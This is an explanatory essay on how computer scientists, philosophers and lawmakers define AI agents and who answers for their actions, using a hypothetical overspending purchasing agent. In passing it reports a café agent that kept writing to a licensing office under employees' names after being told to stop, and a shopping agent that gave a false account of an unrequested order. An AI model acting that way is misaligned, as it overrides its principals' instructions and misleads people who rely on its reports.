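# What counts as an AI agent, and who answers for what it does

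## What does it mean for an AI system to act?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts with some independence in an environment to pursue a goal. "AI system" is the broader term for any software that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment, including spam filters and chatbots. An agent's environment is whatever it can observe or change, such as files, accounts, websites, machines and people. Computer scientists, legislators and public bodies disagree about the details of the definition, especially how much independence a system needs and how directly it must affect its environment. Most of the products that companies now sell as agents combine a large language model, a program that generates text, with conventional software that turns part of that text into operations on other systems.

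An AI system that acts can send an email, delete a database or buy goods before anyone has checked what it is about to do. When the result is bad, somebody bears the loss and somebody may have to explain it. Who they are depends partly on what the system did and partly on who built it, set it up and gave it the task.

### How text becomes action

On its own, a language model only writes. Given a warehouse's stock list, it can write that packing tape is running low and draft an order to a supplier, but the draft has no effect until somebody sends it. To make an agent, developers add tools, which are software that lets the model read from or act on its environment, such as a search engine, a database query or a payment service. The developers describe the tools in the model's input, and the model can then write a structured instruction that names a tool and the values to use with it. According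 to *AgentBound* (2025), a paper on the security of agents, other software then interprets the instruction, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output.

Suppose a wholesaler's AI purchasing agent receives a request to restock packing tape. The model first writes an instruction to look up the current stock. The surrounding software queries the database and adds the answer, forty rolls, to the model's context. The model uses this longer text to write a second instruction, to search a supplier's catalogue, and the software adds the prices it finds. The model's third instruction is to order five hundred rolls. The software sends the order and adds the supplier's confirmation number. The model then writes a short message reporting that the job is done. The cycle stops because this message contains no instruction for a tool.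 The model wrote text four times and never directly accessed the database or the supplier's website, but the supplier received an order because the software carried out the model's instructions.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing the outcome and repeating. For its purposes, a system is an agent only if it has this loop. The report calls the software that runs the loop the harness, which may also contain checkpoints where a person has to approve a step. In the report, saying that an agent "plans" means that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them. "Act" should likewise be read as describing an effect on the environment, leaving open whether the system intends anything.

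The loop is useful because each step can respond to the last. If the catalogue lists the tape as out of stock, that information is added to the context, and the next instruction can name a different supplier. Mistakes carry forward in the same way, since a wrong product code from an early step becomes part of the text that every later step depends on.

Some of these failures have been reported publicly at a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, put an agent nicknamed Mona in charge of the café in April 2026, while human baristas kept making the coffee (Brooks, *The barista is human*, Associated Press, 2026). The agent runs on Google's Gemini model, hires staff and orders stock. In its first week, according to Andon Labs's own account, quoted by Willison in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), it ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected,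 the agent suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

The context also has a maximum length. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) lists 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins among the purchases. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the records of earlier orders had dropped out of the context, so the model's input no longer showed what the agent had already bought. If so, each order may have looked reasonable given the information the model had at the time, even though the total was absurd.

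### Recommending and acting

Some tools only let an agent read information, while others give it write access, the technical ability to change something in its environment. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into perception tools, which fetch data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify the environment directly, for example by editing a file or sending an email or a payment. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which count installations and may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. About nine in ten downloads were for software development, where a typical action is changing a file, so the trend is better evidence of how programmers use agents than of how purchasing departments do, although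 Stein found that use of tools for financial transactions was also growing fast.

Write access lets an AI system's mistakes change records directly. Suppose the wholesaler's system could only recommend purchases, and it recommended the wrong tape. A buyer in the purchasing department might spot the error. If the buyer missed it and ordered the tape, the order would still be a person's act, and the wholesaler would know whom to ask about it. With write access to the ordering system, the AI system could produce almost the same text, but the order would exist before anyone read it. People could still set limits beforehand or try to cancel the order afterwards, but no human decision would come between the output and the changed record. Stein observes that an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its users but cannot itself carry out a harmful act, while the agents that have deleted companies'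 live databases needed tools that could delete them.

In practice, the boundary between recommending and acting can be unclear. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, who gave an agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent added four cartons of eighteen eggs to an online shopping cart, although eggs were not on the list. Smith checked out, and 72 eggs arrived. The agent had changed a record, the cart, but Smith made the purchase. He seems to have relied on the cart without checking it. If so, his approval added little protection, even though the agent's part could be described as a recommendation that he carried out.

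Write access does not by itself mean that an agent runs unsupervised. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates what an agent's tools allow from its autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which the agent's designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and can do very little. Another may have access to a whole computer but ask for the user's feedback as it works. The wholesaler could likewise let its agent place orders but have the harness hold each one until a buyer approves it.

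### Responsibility, liability and accountability

When an agent's action goes wrong, people naturally ask who is responsible, but "responsible" has several meanings. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) distinguishes a forward-looking sense, the obligation to perform a task, from a backward-looking one, a causal link between someone's behaviour and a failure. A head of purchasing is responsible in the first sense for keeping the shelves stocked, whether or not anything goes wrong. Being responsible in the second sense does not by itself mean being to blame. In an example the paper borrows from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, a passenger leaves a seat on a bus empty, and the people on either side of it start talking and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation.

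Liability for harm means being legally required to compensate for it or face a penalty. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The two often go together, but a company can pay compensation in a settlement without explaining anything. Ministers may also have to answer questions in parliament about decisions for which they owe no one money.

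The standard account of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), written about European Union institutions, treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor may be an official or a whole organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct, and explain and justify that conduct where necessary. The forum can then question whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, ranging from fines to a ruined reputation, which the forum need not impose itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose mismanagement may still prompt parliament to act.

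Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody imposes, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. Transparency is not enough either, because publishing a document does not put it before a particular forum. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for language model applications, likewise distinguishes accountability from transparency and explainability. The wholesaler's agent may keep a perfect log of every instruction and result. The log becomes part of an accountability relation when, for example, the head of purchasing has to go through it with the board, and the board can reject the explanation and dismiss the person who gave it. A spending limit constrains the agent in advance but does not require anyone to explain anything, so on Bovens's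 account it is a form of control rather than accountability.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. In Kun's sequence, a person delegates a task to an agent, the forum asks for an explanation, and a responsible party, such as a company, answers the forum's questions about the AI. Discussion, judgement and sanction follow, and then the system is updated. The update matters because, for Kun, the whole process is meant to improve future behaviour. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) also starts with developers and users as actors and bodies such as regulators as forums, and it points out that nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. Smith's agent did produce something like an account. It first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, and when Smith replied that there was no such line, it wrote "that's on me". This was worthless as an explanation,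 and the agent could face no consequences. Whether software could ever be the actor is disputed, but for now a forum that wants an answer needs a person or an organisation to give it.

### The parties

Finding that person can be hard even without AI. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that outsiders cannot tell who did what. One remedy is to hold the organisation to account as a single actor and let it sort out the blame internally. This works less well for an AI agent, because the people who contribute to what it does usually work for different companies.

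The model developer trains the language model. The agent developer builds the harness around it and connects the tools. Downstream developers may then build applications on top of the agent, and the US standards institute NIST distinguishes them from agent developers. The deployer puts the agent to use, typically by connecting it to its own accounts and setting its limits. The user makes the request, and Feng and colleagues allow for users that are AI agents. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. This is often the deployer but can also be the user, as Smith was with the groceries.

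The agent also deals with or affects people outside this chain. A counterparty is on the other side of a transaction, like the wholesalers who supply the café with bread. A bystander is affected without dealing with the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the café's agent wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, and after being told to stop, it did so again under another employee's name. Customers are at risk too. The Washington Times (2026) reported experts' warning that if a customer got food poisoning, it would be unclear who was legally responsible.

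The café's wasted money is much less contentious. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. Andon Labs set up the agent, supplied its budget and runs the café as an experiment, so the loss falls on the company that chose to take the risk. Disputes are more likely when different parties hold these roles.

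### The purchasing agent that overspends

Suppose a wholesaler deploys a purchasing agent that one firm built using a language model another firm developed. The wholesaler has given the agent write access to its ordering system and allows it to place orders of up to 5,000 euros each. An employee asks the agent to restock. It places ten orders of 4,800 euros each with the same supplier, all for the wrong goods, committing 48,000 euros in total. The supplier acts in good faith.

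Each order was 200 euros below the limit, which applied to single orders and not to their sum. The technical controls worked as the wholesaler had configured them and allowed every order, though nobody wanted the result. That the software allowed the orders does not settle whether the agent was entitled to place them on the wholesaler's behalf.

The facts alone don't establish the cause, and who is responsible would depend on the cause. The model may have confused two product codes. The harness may have dropped the earlier orders from the context, as Petersson suspected in Stockholm. The employee's request may have been vague, or the wholesaler may have been careless in setting no limit on the total. Several of these could be true at once.

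Does the wholesaler have to pay the supplier for goods it never wanted? Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* raised a smaller version of this problem for consumers in November 2026. If the wholesaler does pay, can it recover the money from the firm that built the agent, or from the developer of the model? Should somebody have noticed after the second order, and could that person have stopped the third? Would the answers change if the system had been a simple script that reorders whenever stock runs low, or if the employee had clicked "approve" ten times without reading? If each firm can show that its own part worked as designed, who has to explain what happened, to whom, and with what at stake?

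## How do computer scientists decide what counts as an agent?

A short script that orders packing tape whenever stock falls below fifty rolls can send a supplier the same order as the wholesaler's purchasing agent. Whether both are agents depends on the definition, and most technical definitions are one of three kinds. A perceive-and-act definition covers anything that senses its environment and acts on it. A goal-based definition also requires the system to aim at particular outcomes and adapt when the way to reach them changes. An access-based definition covers any system that can choose tools and has write access, whether or not it has goals. The script is an agent only under a perceive-and-act definition, while the purchasing agent probably qualifies under all three.

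### Sensing and acting

*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), gives the best-known perceive-and-act definition. An agent is anything an observer can describe as perceiving its environment through sensors and changing it through effectors. A robot uses cameras and motors, while a program can perceive and act by receiving and producing data. The chapter's examples include the square-root function on a calculator, which perceives keystrokes and acts by displaying a number. Even a clock qualifies as a degenerate case, although it perceives nothing and moves its hands the same way whatever happens around it.

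Russell and Norvig's definition is deliberately broad. They offer the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to sort the world into agents and everything else. An engineer who describes a calculator as an agent can ask what it perceives, what it can do and how well it performs by a standard that people have set for it. They need to set that standard carefully, because a cleaning robot that scores points for the dirt it picks up could do well by bringing in more dirt. The same questions are useful for a purchasing agent. But the definition doesn't help a company decide which of its programs need a spending limit or a human approver, because it is broad enough to include clocks.

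In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) explained why the category of agents is so large. If "environment" means whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, reading input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent. A payroll program would qualify because it reads the hours people worked and prints their payslips. To separate agents from other software, a definition has to restrict what counts as an environment, sensing or acting.

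Russell and Norvig also have a stricter notion, autonomy, which they treat as a matter of degree. In their sense, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. If a manufacturer knew that a clock's owner would fly to Australia on a certain day and programmed the clock to reset itself, the clock would show the right time because of the manufacturer's knowledge, not its own experience. Autonomy more commonly means acting without human direction or approval. The reorder script may run every night for years without anyone looking at it, but it would have no autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, because a programmer fixed the threshold and nothing the script encounters can change it.

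### Acting over time, and for a purpose

Franklin and Graesser noticed that "agent" has two ordinary meanings: someone who acts, and someone who acts in another's place with permission. A wholesaler that deploys a purchasing agent wants something like the second. Franklin and Graesser defined the first, reasoning that anyone who acts for another must be able to act. Their autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. Its actions serve its own agenda and affect what it senses later.

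The payroll program does not meet this definition, because its payslips do not normally change the hours it reads next month and because it runs once and then stops until somebody restarts it. Two programs that do the same task can be classified differently. A spell checker that runs on command is typically not an agent, while one that monitors what a person types and corrects mistakes as they appear might be. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment. Franklin and Graesser point out that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in a room without light. By the same reasoning, the purchasing agent would no longer be an agent if the wholesaler disconnected it from the stock database and the ordering system.

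An agent's "agenda of its own" can be one that its designers built in, so Franklin and Graesser accept a thermostat, with one or two senses and a single action, as an agent. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of another AI textbook, also counts a thermostat as an agent, treating the designer's preference for a pleasant temperature as embedded in the device.

The thermostat also counts as an agent under the definition in Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter on multi-agent systems with the same title as Russell and Norvig's. Wooldridge defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives. An autonomous system acts without intervention from people or other systems and controls its own internal state and behaviour. Wooldridge adds that an agent has only partial control over its environment. It has a set of actions that can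 modify the environment, but an action that worked yesterday may fail today. Actions also have preconditions. Buying a Ferrari, for example, requires enough money. The wholesaler's 5,000-euro limit on each order works as a precondition of this sort.

It is less clear whose objectives count. "Design objectives" suggests the developer's, but lecture slides by Payne (2013), also called *Intelligent Agents*, use "delegated objectives" instead, which fits a system that takes its task from whoever deploys or uses it. A developer may design an agent to complete purchases quickly, while the wholesaler delegates the job of keeping the shelves full at a reasonable price. An agent that quickly places ten orders for the wrong goods meets the developer's objective but not the wholesaler's.

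Wooldridge concedes that people are not used to calling thermostats agents and reserves the term "intelligent agent" for something more flexible. An intelligent agent responds promptly to changes, takes the initiative in pursuing its goals, and interacts with other agents or people. Pursuing a goal is easy on its own, because any ordinary procedure in a program has an intended result, and responding to events is not hard either. Combining the two is hard, because the system must keep working towards its goal but stop when the plan plainly cannot succeed or the goal no longer matters. The purchasing agent failed to do this if it kept ordering after its confirmations named the wrong goods.

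More recent definitions focus mainly on goals. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, characterises agentic AI systems by their ability to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". The last condition excludes the thermostat, whose designer specified what it does at every temperature. The purchasing agent meets that condition, because nobody wrote down which supplier to search or how many rolls to order. If the reorder script places a bad order, an investigator can find the line that caused it and ask the programmer about it, but no such line exists for a language model's choice.

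Shavit and colleagues treat being an agent as a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary between agents and other AI systems. They say a system's "agenticness" rises with the complexity of the goals it can achieve, the complexity of the environments it can handle, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and how far it can work without supervision. The last column of the table therefore gives degrees. The table's other verdicts follow the sources' examples where there are any, and are otherwise judgements about how each definition applies.

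| System | Senses and acts (Russell and Norvig) | Acts over time and affects what it later senses (Franklin and Graesser) | Acts autonomously to meet design objectives (Wooldridge) | Pursues goals over time, behaviour not specified in advance (Shavit and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes: heating the room changes the next reading | Yes, but not an "intelligent" agent | Almost none: it follows one fixed rule |
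| Spam filter | Yes | Doubtful: moving one message rarely affects the next | Yes: it sorts mail without being asked each time | Low: one narrow task with no steps to work out |
| Chatbot without tools | Yes: it receives text and displays text | Doubtful: its reply affects the user's next message, but it waits for each one | Doubtful: it acts only when prompted | Low to moderate: flexible, but it depends on the user to act |
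| Purchasing agent | Yes | Yes, while a job is running | Yes | High for its task: it works out the steps from a short request |

Whether a doubtful case counts as an agent depends on details of how the program works. Franklin and Graesser mention "email filtering agents" as a possible class, and a filter that learns from users' corrections affects its own later input. A chatbot fits Wooldridge's definition poorly because it runs only when someone prompts it. Changing only what is on a screen doesn't disqualify it, since one of his examples of an agent is a program that monitors incoming email, without being prompted, and changes an icon when there are unread messages.

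Like a thermostat, the reorder script responds to a simple measurement, ordering packing tape when stock is low and stopping when stock recovers, so three of the four definitions make it an agent. The definition from Shavit and colleagues all but excludes it, which matches how people talk about such scripts but is little help in judging the danger. If a delivery went missing and the stock count stayed low, the script could place another order every night, and the wholesaler might lose as much money as it did to the purchasing agent.

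### A causal test for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This definition helps distinguish goal-directed behaviour from results that only look purposeful. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water as well as any valve, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

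To test whether a system meets the definition, an experimenter changes how the world responds to the system's actions, gives the system a chance to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes too. Kenton and colleagues call the first step a mechanism intervention because it alters the mechanism that links one event to another. Altering the result of a single trial without warning would show little, since even a very capable system cannot adapt to a change it had no way to discover.

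Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it was heading for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, where the second term is the chance that it slips left and the cheese is there. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that has learned from many trials heads right.

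Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right only one time in ten. Heading right now succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, and after enough trials the mouse switches to the left. Making the ice more slippery has a similar effect. If the cheese is back on the right but the mouse slips three times out of four, its best policy is to head left and slide the other way. The causal graph records both results:

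```
What happens in each trial
    direction chosen  →  square reached  →  cheese won or not

What determines each step
    mouse's policy    →  direction chosen
    state of the ice  →  square reached
    cheese odds       →  cheese won or not

What the policy adapts to
    state of the ice  →  mouse's policy
    cheese odds       →  mouse's policy
```

The last two arrows are the evidence of agency, and a graph of the rock in the pipe would have no such arrows. Two further interventions show what the mouse wants. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so reaching a particular square mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter instead puts the mouse in a square regardless of the direction it chose, it stops adapting to the cheese odds as well, so its earlier adaptation must have depended on what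 its choice could achieve. Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm and prove that it finds the correct decisions and goals under several assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best policy available to them, which probably doesn't hold for software that orders eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. By this definition, the thermostat is therefore not an agent. Its designers, however, would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They treat software trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, in the same way. Training would have produced a different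 policy in a different environment, so the system that includes training is an agent, while the finished policy, which no longer changes, generally is not. They consider this an insight, since simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever created them. The designers would also be the people to hold responsible for a thermostat's behaviour.

The purchasing agent is harder to classify. Suppose the supplier starts selling tape in cartons of fifty, so that an order for "500" now brings 25,000 rolls. If the catalogue mentions the change, the text enters the model's context and the agent may order ten cartons instead. If it does, then over the whole job it has adapted to a change in what its actions do. Yet the model's weights, the numbers set during training, have stayed the same, and so has the rule that maps a given context to an instruction. Whether the policy has changed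 depends on whether "policy" refers to the agent's conduct in the job or to that rule. The wholesaler could at least test the agent's conduct cheaply by running it many times against a simulated supplier, with and without the change.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the graph omits a real decision, the algorithm labels whatever that decision directly affected as decisions. For example, if a graph of the ten orders left out the manager who set the spending limit, the limit itself could look like a decision. The method also merges agents that share a goal. In one of the paper's examples, a human and a robot work towards the same outcome, and the algorithm wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent. It might also merge an employee and a purchasing agent who are both meant to keep shelves full, which would not help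 a board find out which of them caused the loss.

### Does an agent need intentions?

Words such as "goal" and "policy" suggest a mind, and many philosophers think an agent must have one. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming they have subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

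In philosophy, the standard view owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that, on this view, an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has done both, because they are the same event, and it was intentional as turning on the light. Davidson's work also laid the basis for a causal theory, in which an action is intentional if the agent's mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way. A human buyer who mistypes a product code has still acted, because the buyer wanted tape and believed this was how to order it. The purchasing agent's ten orders would be its actions only if something in the software amounted to a desire and a belief. Otherwise the orders are, strictly speaking, events that resulted from what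 people did.

This view may be too strict, since some simple organisms seem to act without mental representations. One response is to treat Davidson's theory as an account of intentional agency that leaves room for more basic kinds. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders defined agency without requiring mental states. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, summarise their three criteria as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability (learning). An observer can check for all three without deciding whether a machine believes anything. The resulting category is broad, and van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects to Floridi's more recent claim that systems like ChatGPT are agents without intelligence. Van Lier would reserve the word "agent" for systems that things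 can be "up to", which is closer to its use in the philosophy of action.

Daniel Dennett offered a way between these positions. He held that it is appropriate to attribute goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. People predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it is trying to capture the queen, without first establishing what is going on inside it. The approach works less well for accidents. An investigator who supposes that the purchasing agent's goal is to restock tape can predict that it will order tape, but not that it will place ten orders for something else. To explain those orders, the investigator has to look at the context, the harness and the model.

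Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* splits agency into five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. For minimal goal-directedness, Dung uses Dennett's test of whether attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behavior. A pocket calculator fails because supposing that it wants correct answers doesn't help to predict what it will display. Language models pass because attributing the goal of accurate text prediction helps to predict their output. But ChatGPT lacks minimal autonomy because it starts only when somebody prompts it, and a language model without tools lacks efficacy because it affects the world only through people who read its text. Intentionality is more demanding than any of these. Dung proposes that a system has it if it holds beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and then revise or endorse them, although there may be other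 ways to qualify. Giving a model tools would raise its efficacy without making it more capable of such reflection.

People who write about governance mostly leave aside whether agents have intentions. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and do not require humanlike mental states. They argue that a robot can cross a room and carry out complex tasks there without having beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the objection that software cannot form true intentions, and use "intention" only to mean whatever prompts an action. Shavit and colleagues likewise separate agenticness from consciousness.

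This seems right for practical purposes. The supplier ships 48,000 euros' worth of goods whether or not the software believed anything. To decide on a spending limit or an approval step, the wholesaler needs to know what the agent can change and how it behaves when something blocks its way. A definition based on causal influence and goal-directed behaviour covers both, but it doesn't settle whether software could ever deserve blame. Because it leaves out intentions to be useful to regulators, it can't serve as evidence that software is the kind of thing people can blame.

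### Access instead of goals

Goals are hard to establish even when they are defined without reference to mental states. The causal test needs repeated experiments, and its result can change with the choice of variables. An access-based definition instead counts a system as an agent if it is configured so that it can choose tools and at least one of them can change something. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also requires products to have write access and a choice of tools, but it adds autonomy, generality and the pursuit of complex goals, which an access-based definition leaves out.

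The main advantage of this definition is that somebody can check whether a system meets it before the system runs. The wholesaler's technical staff can list the purchasing agent's tools and see that one of them places orders, without having to agree on whether the agent has a policy or a mind. The definition also reflects a change that affects the wholesaler's exposure. The same language model is not an agent while it can only draft an order for an employee to send, but becomes one when the wholesaler gives it write access to the ordering system and lets it choose when to use that access. The definition therefore focuses on a decision that a person made and can explain.

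However, it is hard to say what counts as a "choice". The reorder script has write access but runs one fixed operation, so it is not an agent, even though it can waste money in much the same way as one. If a programmer adds a line that switches to a second supplier when the first is out of stock, the script selects between two tools. Most people would say that it still isn't choosing, because the programmer settled the matter in advance. But Shavit and colleagues also require that goal-directed behaviour not be settled in advance, so an access-based definition may need some of the ideas it was supposed to avoid.

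A list of a system's permissions also misses influence that works through people. A system that recommends articles may have no tools to choose from and no write access beyond the page it fills, yet it can change what its readers think. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal intended to remove the system's incentive to shift people's opinions by having it maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks. They show that if developers fit the user model to past clicks, the system's policy can still depend on how its recommendations change people's opinions.

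An agent's goals also matter when somebody tries to stop or correct it. Blocking one supplier's website stops a script that can order only from that supplier, but an agent that adapts may buy the same wrong goods elsewhere. Suppose two purchasing agents with the same tools and the same 5,000-euro limit both ordered the wrong tape, one because of an error in the product list and the other because its training had rewarded large orders. Correcting the list would fix the first, but the second would probably go on ordering too much of the right tape.

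## How do laws and public bodies define AI agents?

Binding laws in the EU and California cover software like the wholesaler's purchasing agent, but they don't define "AI agent". They define a much wider category that also includes spam filters and chatbots, which the EU calls an "AI system" and California calls "artificial intelligence". *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of official definitions, found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in any major treaty, statute or regulation. Public bodies do describe AI agents in guidance, research papers and answers to common questions, but these documents create no legal duties.

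### The legal definition of an AI system

Both laws closely follow a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence defines an AI system as a machine-based system with explicit or implicit objectives. The system infers from its input how to produce outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", and the definition gives predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples.

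Article 3(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, repeats nearly all of this and adds that the system operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) says that the definition covers a wide range of AI systems and that "machine" includes both hardware and software. *California AB 316* (2025) stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. Its definition keeps the objectives, the inference and the influence on environments but leaves out the examples of outputs.

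A system that only gives advice can qualify as AI under the OECD, EU and California definitions. The OECD and the EU list recommendations among the outputs that can influence an environment, and a system that suggests buying tape may well lead a wholesaler's buyer to order some. The system qualifies even if the buyer ignores the suggestion, because the definitions require only that its output "can" have an influence. California's law has no such list, but a suggestion on the buyer's screen can still influence what happens in the warehouse. If the wholesaler gives the system write access and lets it place orders itself, its legal category stays the same. Influence on the environment therefore doesn't distinguish agents from other AI in these texts. Autonomy doesn't either, since a system with "varying levels" of autonomy may have very little.

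The word "infers" excludes some software. The reorder script is probably not an AI system, because its programmer left nothing for it to infer. These laws therefore group the system that recommends purchases with the purchasing agent rather than with the script. An access-based definition would cover only the purchasing agent.

Some people have doubted whether the EU's wording covers agents at all. *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions. *Agents and the EU Act*, a guide from the security company Netskope, notes that the Commission's early statements left open whether an agent's action is an "output". The Act's examples of outputs sound like things a system produces for somebody to use, rather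 than actions such as placing an order.

The doubt seems weak. The words "such as" leave the list of outputs open, and an order could count as a decision. The purchasing agent's model also produced an output in the ordinary sense, text that named a tool and a quantity, before the harness sent the order. Commission staff have since answered the question in an online FAQ. Netskope quotes them as saying that the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* adds that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model, and will typically be an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says it can hardly be more precise, because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use it for different kinds of product.

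The EU AI Act may impose few duties even when an agent counts as an AI system. Sage IT's *How Does the EU AI Act Apply to AI Agents* explains that the Act's obligations depend on how somebody uses the system. Ordering packing tape is unlikely to be a high-risk use, while screening job applicants normally would be. The Act could therefore cover an agent that wastes 48,000 euros but require little of the companies behind it. Amendments adopted in 2026 moved the main dates for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

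### The OECD's study of existing definitions

In February 2026 the OECD published a working paper on agents, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*. It collects the features that existing definitions mention most often and matches them to the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, who wrote the paper, reviewed 18 sources, and more than 190 experts attended a workshop on the subject in November 2025.

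All 18 sources mention objectives and outputs, and the outputs are typically actions. Autonomy is also common. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference appear in many of the sources but not all, and inference is often only implied. Data and input are the least common, appearing in 4 sources.

Every source mentions outputs, but some omit influence, perhaps because their writers thought "action" already implied it. Most writers also seem to have taken for granted that software needs input. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, by contrast, found causal impact in all seven definitions they reviewed, so the result may depend on which definitions researchers choose and whether they count what a definition only implies. The counts describe how people use the word "agent", but a regulator can't use them to determine which feature makes a system risky.

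The study also distinguishes AI agents from agentic AI, two terms that companies often use interchangeably. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive their environment and act on it with some autonomy. They pursue particular goals, use tools when necessary and adjust when their inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI generally means several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods, in less predictable environments and with minimal human supervision.

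The wholesaler's purchasing agent is an AI agent in this sense. If the wholesaler used one agent to forecast demand, another to compare suppliers and a third to place orders, and left them to keep the warehouse stocked for a year, together they would be agentic AI. An investigator tracing the cause of a bad order would then have to check more than the agent that placed it, because that agent might have been following another agent's faulty forecast.

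The OECD's description of agentic AI combines several features that don't always occur together. The agent at the café in Stockholm has been hiring staff and ordering stock for months in a fairly unpredictable environment. If it is a single agent, it does not meet that description only because it has no other agents to coordinate with. A company deciding how closely to supervise such a system would probably learn more from how long it runs and what it can buy than from whether it coordinates with other agents.

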